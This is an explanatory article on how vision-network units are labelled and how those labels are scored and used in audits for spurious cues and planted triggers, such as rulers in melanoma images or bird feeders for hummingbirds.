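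None of the top images shows water, which is a clue, but few people would notice because most photographs have no water in them. Even counting might reveal little. If 1% of photographs with fur also show water, 100 randomly chosen photographs with fur would include no water 37% of the time.

The images with the lowest activations don't reveal the inhibitor, because the ReLU gives 0 for the swimming dog, an empty street and the open sea. Their pre-activations are −1, 0 and −4, so ranking images by pre-activation puts the sea at the bottom and shows that it inhibits the unit. Measuring recall over many kinds of furry animal would also show that something is missing from the label, though not what it is.

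### Programs that write labels

Large networks have too many units for people to label by hand. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) traces automated labelling methods back to Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017). Network Dissection uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to more than a thousand concepts. For each unit and concept, it counts the pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present, then divides by the number of pixels where at least one of these is true. The result is called the intersection over union (IoU).

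Network Dissection compares positions, so it can distinguish sand from sea in a photograph of a beach. But it can use only concepts that somebody has marked, and its threshold for a label is low: an IoU above 0.04. If the unit is active on 100 pixels and a bus covers 100 pixels, 8 shared pixels are enough for the label "bus".

Gale and colleagues took the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks and looked at each unit's top 60 ImageNet photographs. No unit reached the 75% criterion, and for one unit none of the 60 photographs were classed as buses. This doesn't quite refute the original labels, because each ImageNet photograph has only one class, and a street scene filed under another class may still contain a bus.

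Two later methods don't use marked pixels. MILAN (2022) describes a unit's top images with a captioning network trained on people's descriptions of image regions. Its descriptions aren't limited to a list of words, but the people who wrote the training descriptions also saw only the images that activated units most strongly. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to compare a unit's top images with every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words, and favours a word that fits these images better than it fits images in general. If the right word isn't on the list, the method labels the unit with the closest wrong word.

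None of these methods tests the label on new images before assigning it. Two methods from 2026 do.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels a unit by having a language model propose concepts repeatedly. The program starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones. The language model receives these names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator generates five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label.

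For one unit of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes, the highest-scoring names in the starting vocabulary were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The third proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46 and became the unit's label. On average, 25% of the final labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

In the same case, the final label leaves out pool tables, although they activate the unit more than dumbbells do. The summary step combined the two as "table-based exercise", which scored only 0.66. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search concentrates on the highest-scoring idea and neglects a unit's other meanings, though the list of tried concepts preserves some evidence of them.

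Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, handle multiple meanings more directly. Their method, SIEVE, has three stages:

1. It skips units without a clear preference. The activation that only 1% of photographs exceed must be at least about ten times the unit's median activation.
2. It takes the unit's top 20 photographs, crops each to the most active region and sorts the crops into groups of similar ones. CLIP then picks two concepts from a fixed list for each group.
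3. A generator draws pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more than 99% of photographs do, and concepts with a below-average rate are dropped.

One ResNet-18 unit got two candidate labels from its top photographs, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Both must have looked reasonable in the photographs, and only new pictures could separate them. The activation rates on generated pictures were 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so only the coat label was kept. This third stage, which tests labels on generated pictures, can also expose a label that names the wrong part of a scene, if the generator draws that part without its usual surroundings.

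The table compares the three methods that don't need marked pixels or trained captions.

| Source of error | CLIP-Dissect | LINE | SIEVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit has a second meaning | Missed | Visible at most in the list of tried concepts | Caught if it appears in the top 20 photographs |
| The right word isn't on the list | Missed | Caught if the language model proposes it | Wrong words may be dropped, but the right one isn't found |
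| The named object only accompanies the cause | Missed | Caught if the generator draws the object alone | Caught if the generator draws the object alone |
| Other things activate the unit moderately | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Something inhibits the unit | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows are the same because generated pictures test only what a label includes. A picture of fur doesn't show what happens when water is added, and a picture of a dog gives no information about the 4,500 images without dogs that also activate the unit.

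Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86% for ResNet-50, against 45% to 58% for earlier methods. They calculated this average after dropping the weak concepts, which would raise any method's score. Without the third stage, the average was 73%, which is a fairer comparison and still higher than the earlier methods. The result also depends on the generator. On a network trained on satellite images, which the generator drew badly, the rate was 75%.

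### Scores that accept a wrong label

Researchers have used many different scores to judge labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that nearly all of these scores can be written as a comparison of two lists. One contains the unit's activation for every image, and the other records whether each image shows the labelled concept. This let them test 18 scores in the same way.

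Their small example uses photographs of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the first three, so the correct label is "pet". The label "animal" is too broad, but its precision is still 100% because everything that activates the unit is an animal. The label "dog" is too narrow, but its recall is still 100% because the unit fires on every dog. Neither measure is therefore enough on its own to rule out a wrong label. The IoU is 1 for "pet" and lower for the other two labels. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.

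Two tests are based on this idea. The missing labels test starts with the correct concept and removes its label from a random half of the images that have it. The extra labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it. A good score should fall in both tests.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for the 50 photographs of harps in a set of 50,000 and 0 for the others. The correct label, "harp", gets 1 on every score in the table. AUC is the probability that a photograph with the concept activates the unit more than a photograph without it, with ties counting as half.

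| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | No |
| AUC | 0.9997 | 0.75 | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.9995 | 0.5 | No |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | Yes |

Most failures occur because a typical concept appears in few images. Accuracy is the share of images on which the label and the unit agree, and in nearly all of these the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. In the dog example, the label "dog" has an accuracy of 87%, but a label that fits no image would have 85%.

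The results were similar on real units from vision and language models. When half the labels were missing, AUC fell noticeably for only 53% of units, and the difference in mean activation fell noticeably for only 60%. Precision never fell when labels were added. Correlation fell for more than 99% of units in both tests. The scores that passed were correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

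Precision's failure matters most in practice, because a common way to check labels measures only precision. People see a unit's top images and judge whether the label fits. Some researchers add an equal number of random images, but even correlation then failed the extra labels test, because half of the sample were still top images.

Passing is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct labels are known, such as a classifier's output units. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, AUC 0.76 and precision 0.67, where 1 is perfect. We can't be sure the scores would compare the same way on hidden units, many of which may have no correct short label.

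### Testing a label on generated images

A free-form label such as "curly dense coat" is hard to test because no dataset records which photographs match it. CoSy, a benchmark by Kopf and colleagues, therefore uses an image generator to create pictures from the label, then compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs.

They first checked the procedure on output units, whose correct labels are the class names. In four networks, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. They then tested labels for units in the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network, and MILAN's between 0.44 and 0.65. Some of MILAN's descriptions, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard to draw, so its low score may be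 partly due to poorly generated images. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers, where units often respond to patterns that have no everyday name.

A high score on this benchmark is good evidence that the labelled thing activates the unit, but little evidence about what else does. Suppose the unit for cats, foxes and cars fires equally on all three, and together they make up 6% of the ordinary photographs. The label "fox" then has an AUC of 0.97. CoSy uses AUC and a difference in mean activation. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with generated images have a reason to use such scores, because some of the ordinary photographs will contain the concept without anyone having marked it, and a stricter score would penalise a correct label for these. But a label can also score well on these measures when the unit responds to other things, so Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining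 generated images with a measure of precision on real ones.

The results for LINE show how much the choice of score matters. Its labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Because CoSy's scores had failed the tests above, and both LINE and CoSy relied on generated images, Zaigrajew and colleagues also used a second score. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to rate how well each label fits each photograph in a dataset, and correlated these ratings with the unit's activations.

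| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting vocabulary only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE scored highest on both measures, but its correlation of 0.047 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activations. Repeated guessing raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and left the correlation almost unchanged, so most of the gain was at the top of the activation range. Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of the top images, had the lowest AUC of the four but nearly matched LINE on photographs.

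The correlations may understate how good the labels are, because SigLIP's ratings are imperfect and even a perfect label that only indicates whether something is present can't predict how strongly the unit responds to it. But the correlations are probably also low partly because the labels are incomplete. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined each unit's three best concepts into one label, the correlation for a ResNet-18 rose from 0.057 to 0.097.

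### Taking the concept out of the picture

One can also test a label by removing the named thing from a photograph and checking whether the activation drops. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this by instructing an image-editing model to remove only the labelled object. When it removed a volcano from a photograph that strongly activated their "volcano" unit, the activation fell almost to zero. The same happened with a steam train.

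This test uses real photographs and is meant to change only one thing, but the editing model sometimes left the object in place or altered something else. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the original, which may have lowered the activation by itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues had to inspect the images by hand and published examples rather than an overall success rate. A useful control would be to remove an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph, since a drop in activation could then only come from the editing or from something the unit responds to that the label leaves out.

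Removing an object from a photograph, even cleanly, also removes everything that belongs to it. A volcano's smoke, slopes and triangular outline disappear with it, and the unit may have been responding to any of these. Removing the smoke alone would help to separate them. The test also can't reveal a second meaning, because someone has to choose the photographs, and they choose them to suit the label. If a unit responds to both foxes and cars, someone testing the label "fox" would remove only foxes and miss the response to cars.

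## What do wrong labels do to an audit of a vision model?

Many audits of vision models look for spurious cues, which are features that accompany a class in the training data without being part of it. For example, if doctors usually lay a ruler beside suspicious moles, a network that learns from their photographs may treat rulers as a sign of melanoma, a skin cancer. Test photographs from the same doctors won't reveal this, because the rulers lead to correct answers there too. The auditor therefore has to look inside the network, and uses the units' labels to decide which units to examine more closely.

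### From units to findings

A typical audit has four steps:

1. List the units. Auditors often start with the second-to-last layer, because each class score is a weighted sum of its activations.
2. Label each unit from synthesised pictures or top-activating images.
3. Compare the labels with a list of forbidden concepts and flag the matches.
4. Test whether the network's output depends on each flagged concept, for example by showing it rulers on healthy skin.

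Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate most of the labelling and flagging. Their program crops a unit's top-activating photographs to the relevant region, uses a model like CLIP to turn each crop into a list of numbers, and averages the lists. It compares this average with text descriptions of valid and spurious concepts, and a person inspects the units that match neither. The program also estimates how much each unit contributes to a prediction, since a unit that detects rulers does no harm if it doesn't affect the network's output.

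### Missed concepts and false alarms

An auditor misses a concept when the images or the label leave it out. Gradient ascent may fail to find the concept when silent or saturated units block the gradient, as in the three-pixel example. A single picture of a polysemantic unit may show only skin texture when the unit also responds to rulers, and a strong natural-image prior may remove an unnatural pattern such as a printed scale. With top-activating images, the auditor misses any concept that the dataset lacks. A labelling program can't label a unit "ruler", even from a perfect picture, if that word isn't in its list of possible labels.

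False alarms occur when the images or the label include something the unit doesn't specifically detect. Suppose a unit detects sharp dark edges, which help to outline a mole. If rulers have the sharpest edges in the dataset, the unit's top images will all show rulers and the auditor will flag the unit. An image generator may add a ruler to the picture for the same reason. Weight projection can show a pattern whose path through the network is inactive for nearly all photographs. A correct label can also raise a false alarm if the model's output hardly depends on the unit.

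Suppose a network has 1,000 units, and 10 of them detect rulers, the forbidden concept. The labels correctly flag 80% of those 10 and wrongly flag 2% of the other 990.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects rulers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Doesn't detect rulers | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
| Total | about 28 | about 972 | 1,000 |

Only 29% of the flags are correct, because harmless units outnumber ruler units 99 to 1. If only one unit detected rulers, fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct on average. A network with no ruler units would still get about 20 flags, and chance would often shift that number by 4 or 5. The number of flags is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a problem.

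Testing the output can remove most of the false alarms. If the test confirms 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 7 true flags and 1 false one remain. But the auditor never tests the 2 units that the labels missed. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the network has learned to detect rulers, since one correct flag is enough to show that. Someone who wants to remove the network's dependence on rulers needs to find all 10 units.

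Labelling errors may also occur together. If each label were wrong independently of the others, the chance of missing all 10 ruler units would be about 1 in 10 million. But if the labelling program's vocabulary doesn't include the word "ruler", the auditor will miss all of them.

### Planted triggers

Measuring how often an audit misses faults requires a model whose faults are already known. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). Each fault links a trigger to an unrelated class. For example, the network learned to classify photographs that contain a fork as "cicada".

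Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley, pasted into a photograph. Another four were styles, such as jelly beans, applied to the whole image. The remaining four were everyday objects that already appeared in some photographs. On new images, the model predicted the intended class 92–98% of the time with the patches, 82–100% with the styles and 31–43% with the objects.

The researchers then made pictures with nine methods and kept the ten best from each. For every method, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

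| Average result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Best | Pictures of the class output, drawn by a small network that computes each pixel's colour; two kinds of patch from an image generator; patches cut from real photographs |
| Middle | Pictures of hidden units, drawn by the same kind of small network; patches optimised pixel by pixel |
| Worst | Pictures of the class output or hidden units from a search over waves; TABOR, a program that looks for small triggers |

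None of the methods let people identify more than half of the triggers, and none helped with the styles. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results for hidden units matter most for an audit that goes through a network unit by unit. Casper and colleagues chose these units by doubling the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and keeping the ten that most raised the target class's score. Pictures of these units helped people less than pictures of the class output. The researchers think this is because a network usually recognises a trigger from activity across several units, and because each unit's picture also shows irrelevant things. If so, an auditor could label every unit correctly and still miss a concept that no single unit represents.

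The generated patches and the photograph patches have an advantage over ordinary activation maximisation because they show things that change the network's output. The search that produced them tested this by pasting patches into many photographs and measuring the effect on the network's classification.

In some ways, the test was easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew which class each trigger produced and participants had only eight options. Casper and colleagues also note that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find. But 12 triggers in one network are a small sample, and a method that fails on them may still be useful elsewhere.

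### The 2024 competition

A competition the following year used the same network, and the score to beat was 49% (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, that score means they recognised about 42% of them. One entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record with an improved version of the generated patches.

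The network also contained four secret triggers, all everyday objects, which the teams had to identify using any method they chose. The triggers worked on only 18–40% of images. The table shows each team's guesses, with the class each trigger produces in brackets.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
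| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

Some of the wrong guesses may reflect things the network had learned normally, such as that boxing gloves go with punching bags or that a barrel looks like a drum. Prototype Generation, which uses activation maximisation with weak priors, reports a similar problem. Maximising the class score tended to hide subtle features such as triggers behind the stronger natural features of the class, so the team changed the objective.

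TextCAVs uses words instead of pictures. It estimates how sensitive a class score is to each of many words, using CLIP to translate the words into the network's activations. It then compares these sensitivities with those of an ordinary ImageNet network and keeps the words with the largest difference. RFLA-Gen2 also compared the network with one that had no planted triggers. The two entries that found all four triggers therefore both relied on a clean network, which an auditor may not have. Even with that comparison, the style triggers remained hard to find.

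### Cues that nobody has named

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding it to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class.

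They tested attribution methods, which highlight parts of an image; TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user names; and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. They did not test feature visualisation, but the problem they studied applies to it too, because an auditor must recognise a suspicious pattern without knowing it in advance.

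The table shows the attribution results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. Each score measures the similarity between two images, and Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Highlights match the tag, dependent network | Highlights match the tag, clean network | Similarity of the two networks' highlights, no tag present |
|---|---|---|---|
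| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag moderately well in the dependent network, but also to some extent in the clean one, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores in all three columns, which fits the earlier finding that its pictures depend more on the photograph than on the network.

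The researchers concluded that, when no tag was present, the methods would not warn an auditor. For the other three methods, the low similarities in the last column mean that the two networks' highlights differed, but an auditor usually has only one of the networks and can't see the difference. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants had been told about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that depended on a spurious cue.

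| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been told about possible cues and saw TCAV results rejected the classifier. Explanations made people who hadn't been told about the cues less confident in the classifier, but they did not reject it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

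### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

Inspecting a network's features has revealed spurious cues. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such cues in a ResNet50 trained to withstand adversarial examples. They chose this network because gradient ascent on an ordinary one would have produced noise.

They examined combinations of units, called directions, instead of single units. For each class, they multiplied the activations in the second-to-last layer by the class's weights, then looked for the directions in which the results varied most across that class's training photographs. This can separate photographs that contain a cue from those that don't.

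Suppose two units contribute 3 and 2 to the "hummingbird" score when a photograph contains a bird feeder, and 1 and 1 when it doesn't. If half of the photographs contain a feeder, the average contributions are 2 and 1.5. The contributions differ from these averages by (1, 0.5) with a feeder and by (−1, −0.5) without one, so all the variation lies along one direction. Relative to the average score, variation along this direction adds 1.5 when a feeder is present and subtracts 1.5 when it isn't.

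For each class, the researchers synthesised pictures of the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. Each picture started as a uniform grey image, which the synthesis could change only by a limited amount. A person then looked at each picture with five training photographs and heat maps of the relevant regions, and marked the direction as spurious only if all three pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained, including graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus plants for "koala".

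To confirm such findings, Neuhaus and colleagues searched a collection of 9 million photographs for images containing the cue but not the class object. Four networks, three of them ordinary, classified photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues and used them to test other networks. In the table, the AUC measures how well the class probability separates real photographs of the class from photographs of the cue alone (1 is best).

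| Network | Average AUC | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 trained against adversarial examples | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger dataset | 0.910 | 0.913 |

The correction removes a spurious direction's contribution whenever that contribution is positive. In the hummingbird example, this lowers the score of a photograph with a feeder from 5 to 3.5. For the ResNet50, the correction reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 57.4% to 56.8%.

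These tests provide much stronger evidence than the pictures alone, but they don't show how often the networks fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected photographs that at least two of the four original networks had misclassified. It is also unknown how many spurious cues the search missed.

In the earlier project that produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, researchers inspected the five single units that contributed most to each class on average. For "hummingbird", these five units responded to similar photographs, and none revealed the bird feeder. Perfect labels for all five wouldn't have helped, because the researchers were looking at the wrong units.

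### Oxen, rulers and red skin

Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to audit the "ox" class of a ResNet50. Some important units didn't match any concept on their initial list. Inspecting these units by hand showed that they responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which appear with oxen in some ImageNet photographs. An audit that looked only for listed concepts would have missed these responses.

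To test the output, they generated images without oxen that showed palm trees, carts and Indian people. When only one of these concepts was present, the "ox" scores barely overlapped with those of real ox photographs (AUC above 0.98). When all three were present, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely classes for more than half of the images. If the researchers had tested each concept only on its own, they might have dismissed all three as false alarms.

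In each of the 26 other ImageNet classes they examined, some of the units that contributed to the score matched spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel". This result comes from labels and estimated contributions, so it doesn't show how often such concepts change a prediction.

In a network trained to detect melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues found units that responded to rulers, plasters and reddish skin. The network relied strongly on plasters and red skin as signs that a mole was not melanoma. The researchers tried to correct this by switching off 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on photographs without these cues rose slightly, but the network remained very sensitive to the cues. Adding a reddish tint to photographs of other skin conditions still reduced accuracy on them by more than 20%. Only retraining the network on images with randomly added cues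 greatly reduced the problem.

One possible explanation is that the labels missed other units that carried information about the cues, like the 2 missed units in the hypothetical audit. Whatever the reason, removing every flagged unit doesn't establish that the model no longer depends on a cue, so the auditor has to repeat the output test afterwards.

### Exploration or confirmation?

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation for exploration, not confirmation. An auditor who sees a ruler in a unit's picture has a reason to test whether the network uses rulers, but it may not, and it may use them even if no ruler appears. A model's owner can also change what the visualisations show while leaving the model's behaviour on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations are not a reliable tool for outside auditors such as regulators.

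The argument for synthesised pictures is that they can suggest faults that no available test set would reveal. Casper and colleagues point out that a method based on a dataset can only show how a network handles the features in that dataset. If the auditor already has photographs that reveal a fault, checking the network's answers on them may work just as well as an interpretability tool. For example, photographs of hummingbirds at feeders can't show how the network responds when the bird is absent, but a synthesised picture of a feeder without a bird would suggest testing that case.

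These positions are compatible, because a misleading picture can still suggest a useful test. If the test shows that the network classifies photographs of empty bird feeders as hummingbirds, the fault is real however the auditor came to suspect it. But a finding that the model has no such fault depends on how many faults the pictures and labels would have revealed. Geirhos's warning therefore applies most strongly to audits that find no faults.

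An auditor can estimate the audit's detection rate by planting known triggers in a copy of the model and asking a colleague to find them. If the colleague finds 10 out of 12, the estimated rate is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 98%. The rate for natural faults may be lower if planted triggers are easier to find.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can't judge a unit's label without knowing how the auditor arrived at it. The table shows, with invented numbers, what the report might contain for one flagged unit.

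| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | Activation maximisation with random shifts and a penalty on total variation |
| Objective | The unit's pre-activation |
| Starts | 20 from noise and 20 from photographs; 3 from noise and 14 from photographs produced ruler-like pictures |
| Saturated units | 35% of units in the layer below had a slope under 0.001 at the start, and 20% at the end |
| Test on held-out images | Adding a ruler to 400 photographs of healthy skin raised the share classified as melanoma from 4% to 19% |

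The method entry should include settings such as the strength of any penalty, since these and the objective affect what the picture shows. In this example, the difference between the starts suggests that searches from noise often miss the ruler, so an auditor using only noise might well have concluded that it wasn't there. When a high share of units are saturated, a cue's absence from the pictures is also weak evidence that the model doesn't respond to it.

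Held-out images are images that were not used to choose the label. If the auditor tests the label "ruler" on the photographs used to choose it, the result will look better than it should. The test also needs a control, such as adding a pencil of the same size, to check that the network responds specifically to rulers and not to any long object.

The report should give the number of images even when the test finds no errors. If the model classifies none of 300 randomly chosen photographs of healthy skin with a ruler as melanoma, the true rate of this error could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With only 30 photographs, it could be almost 10%.
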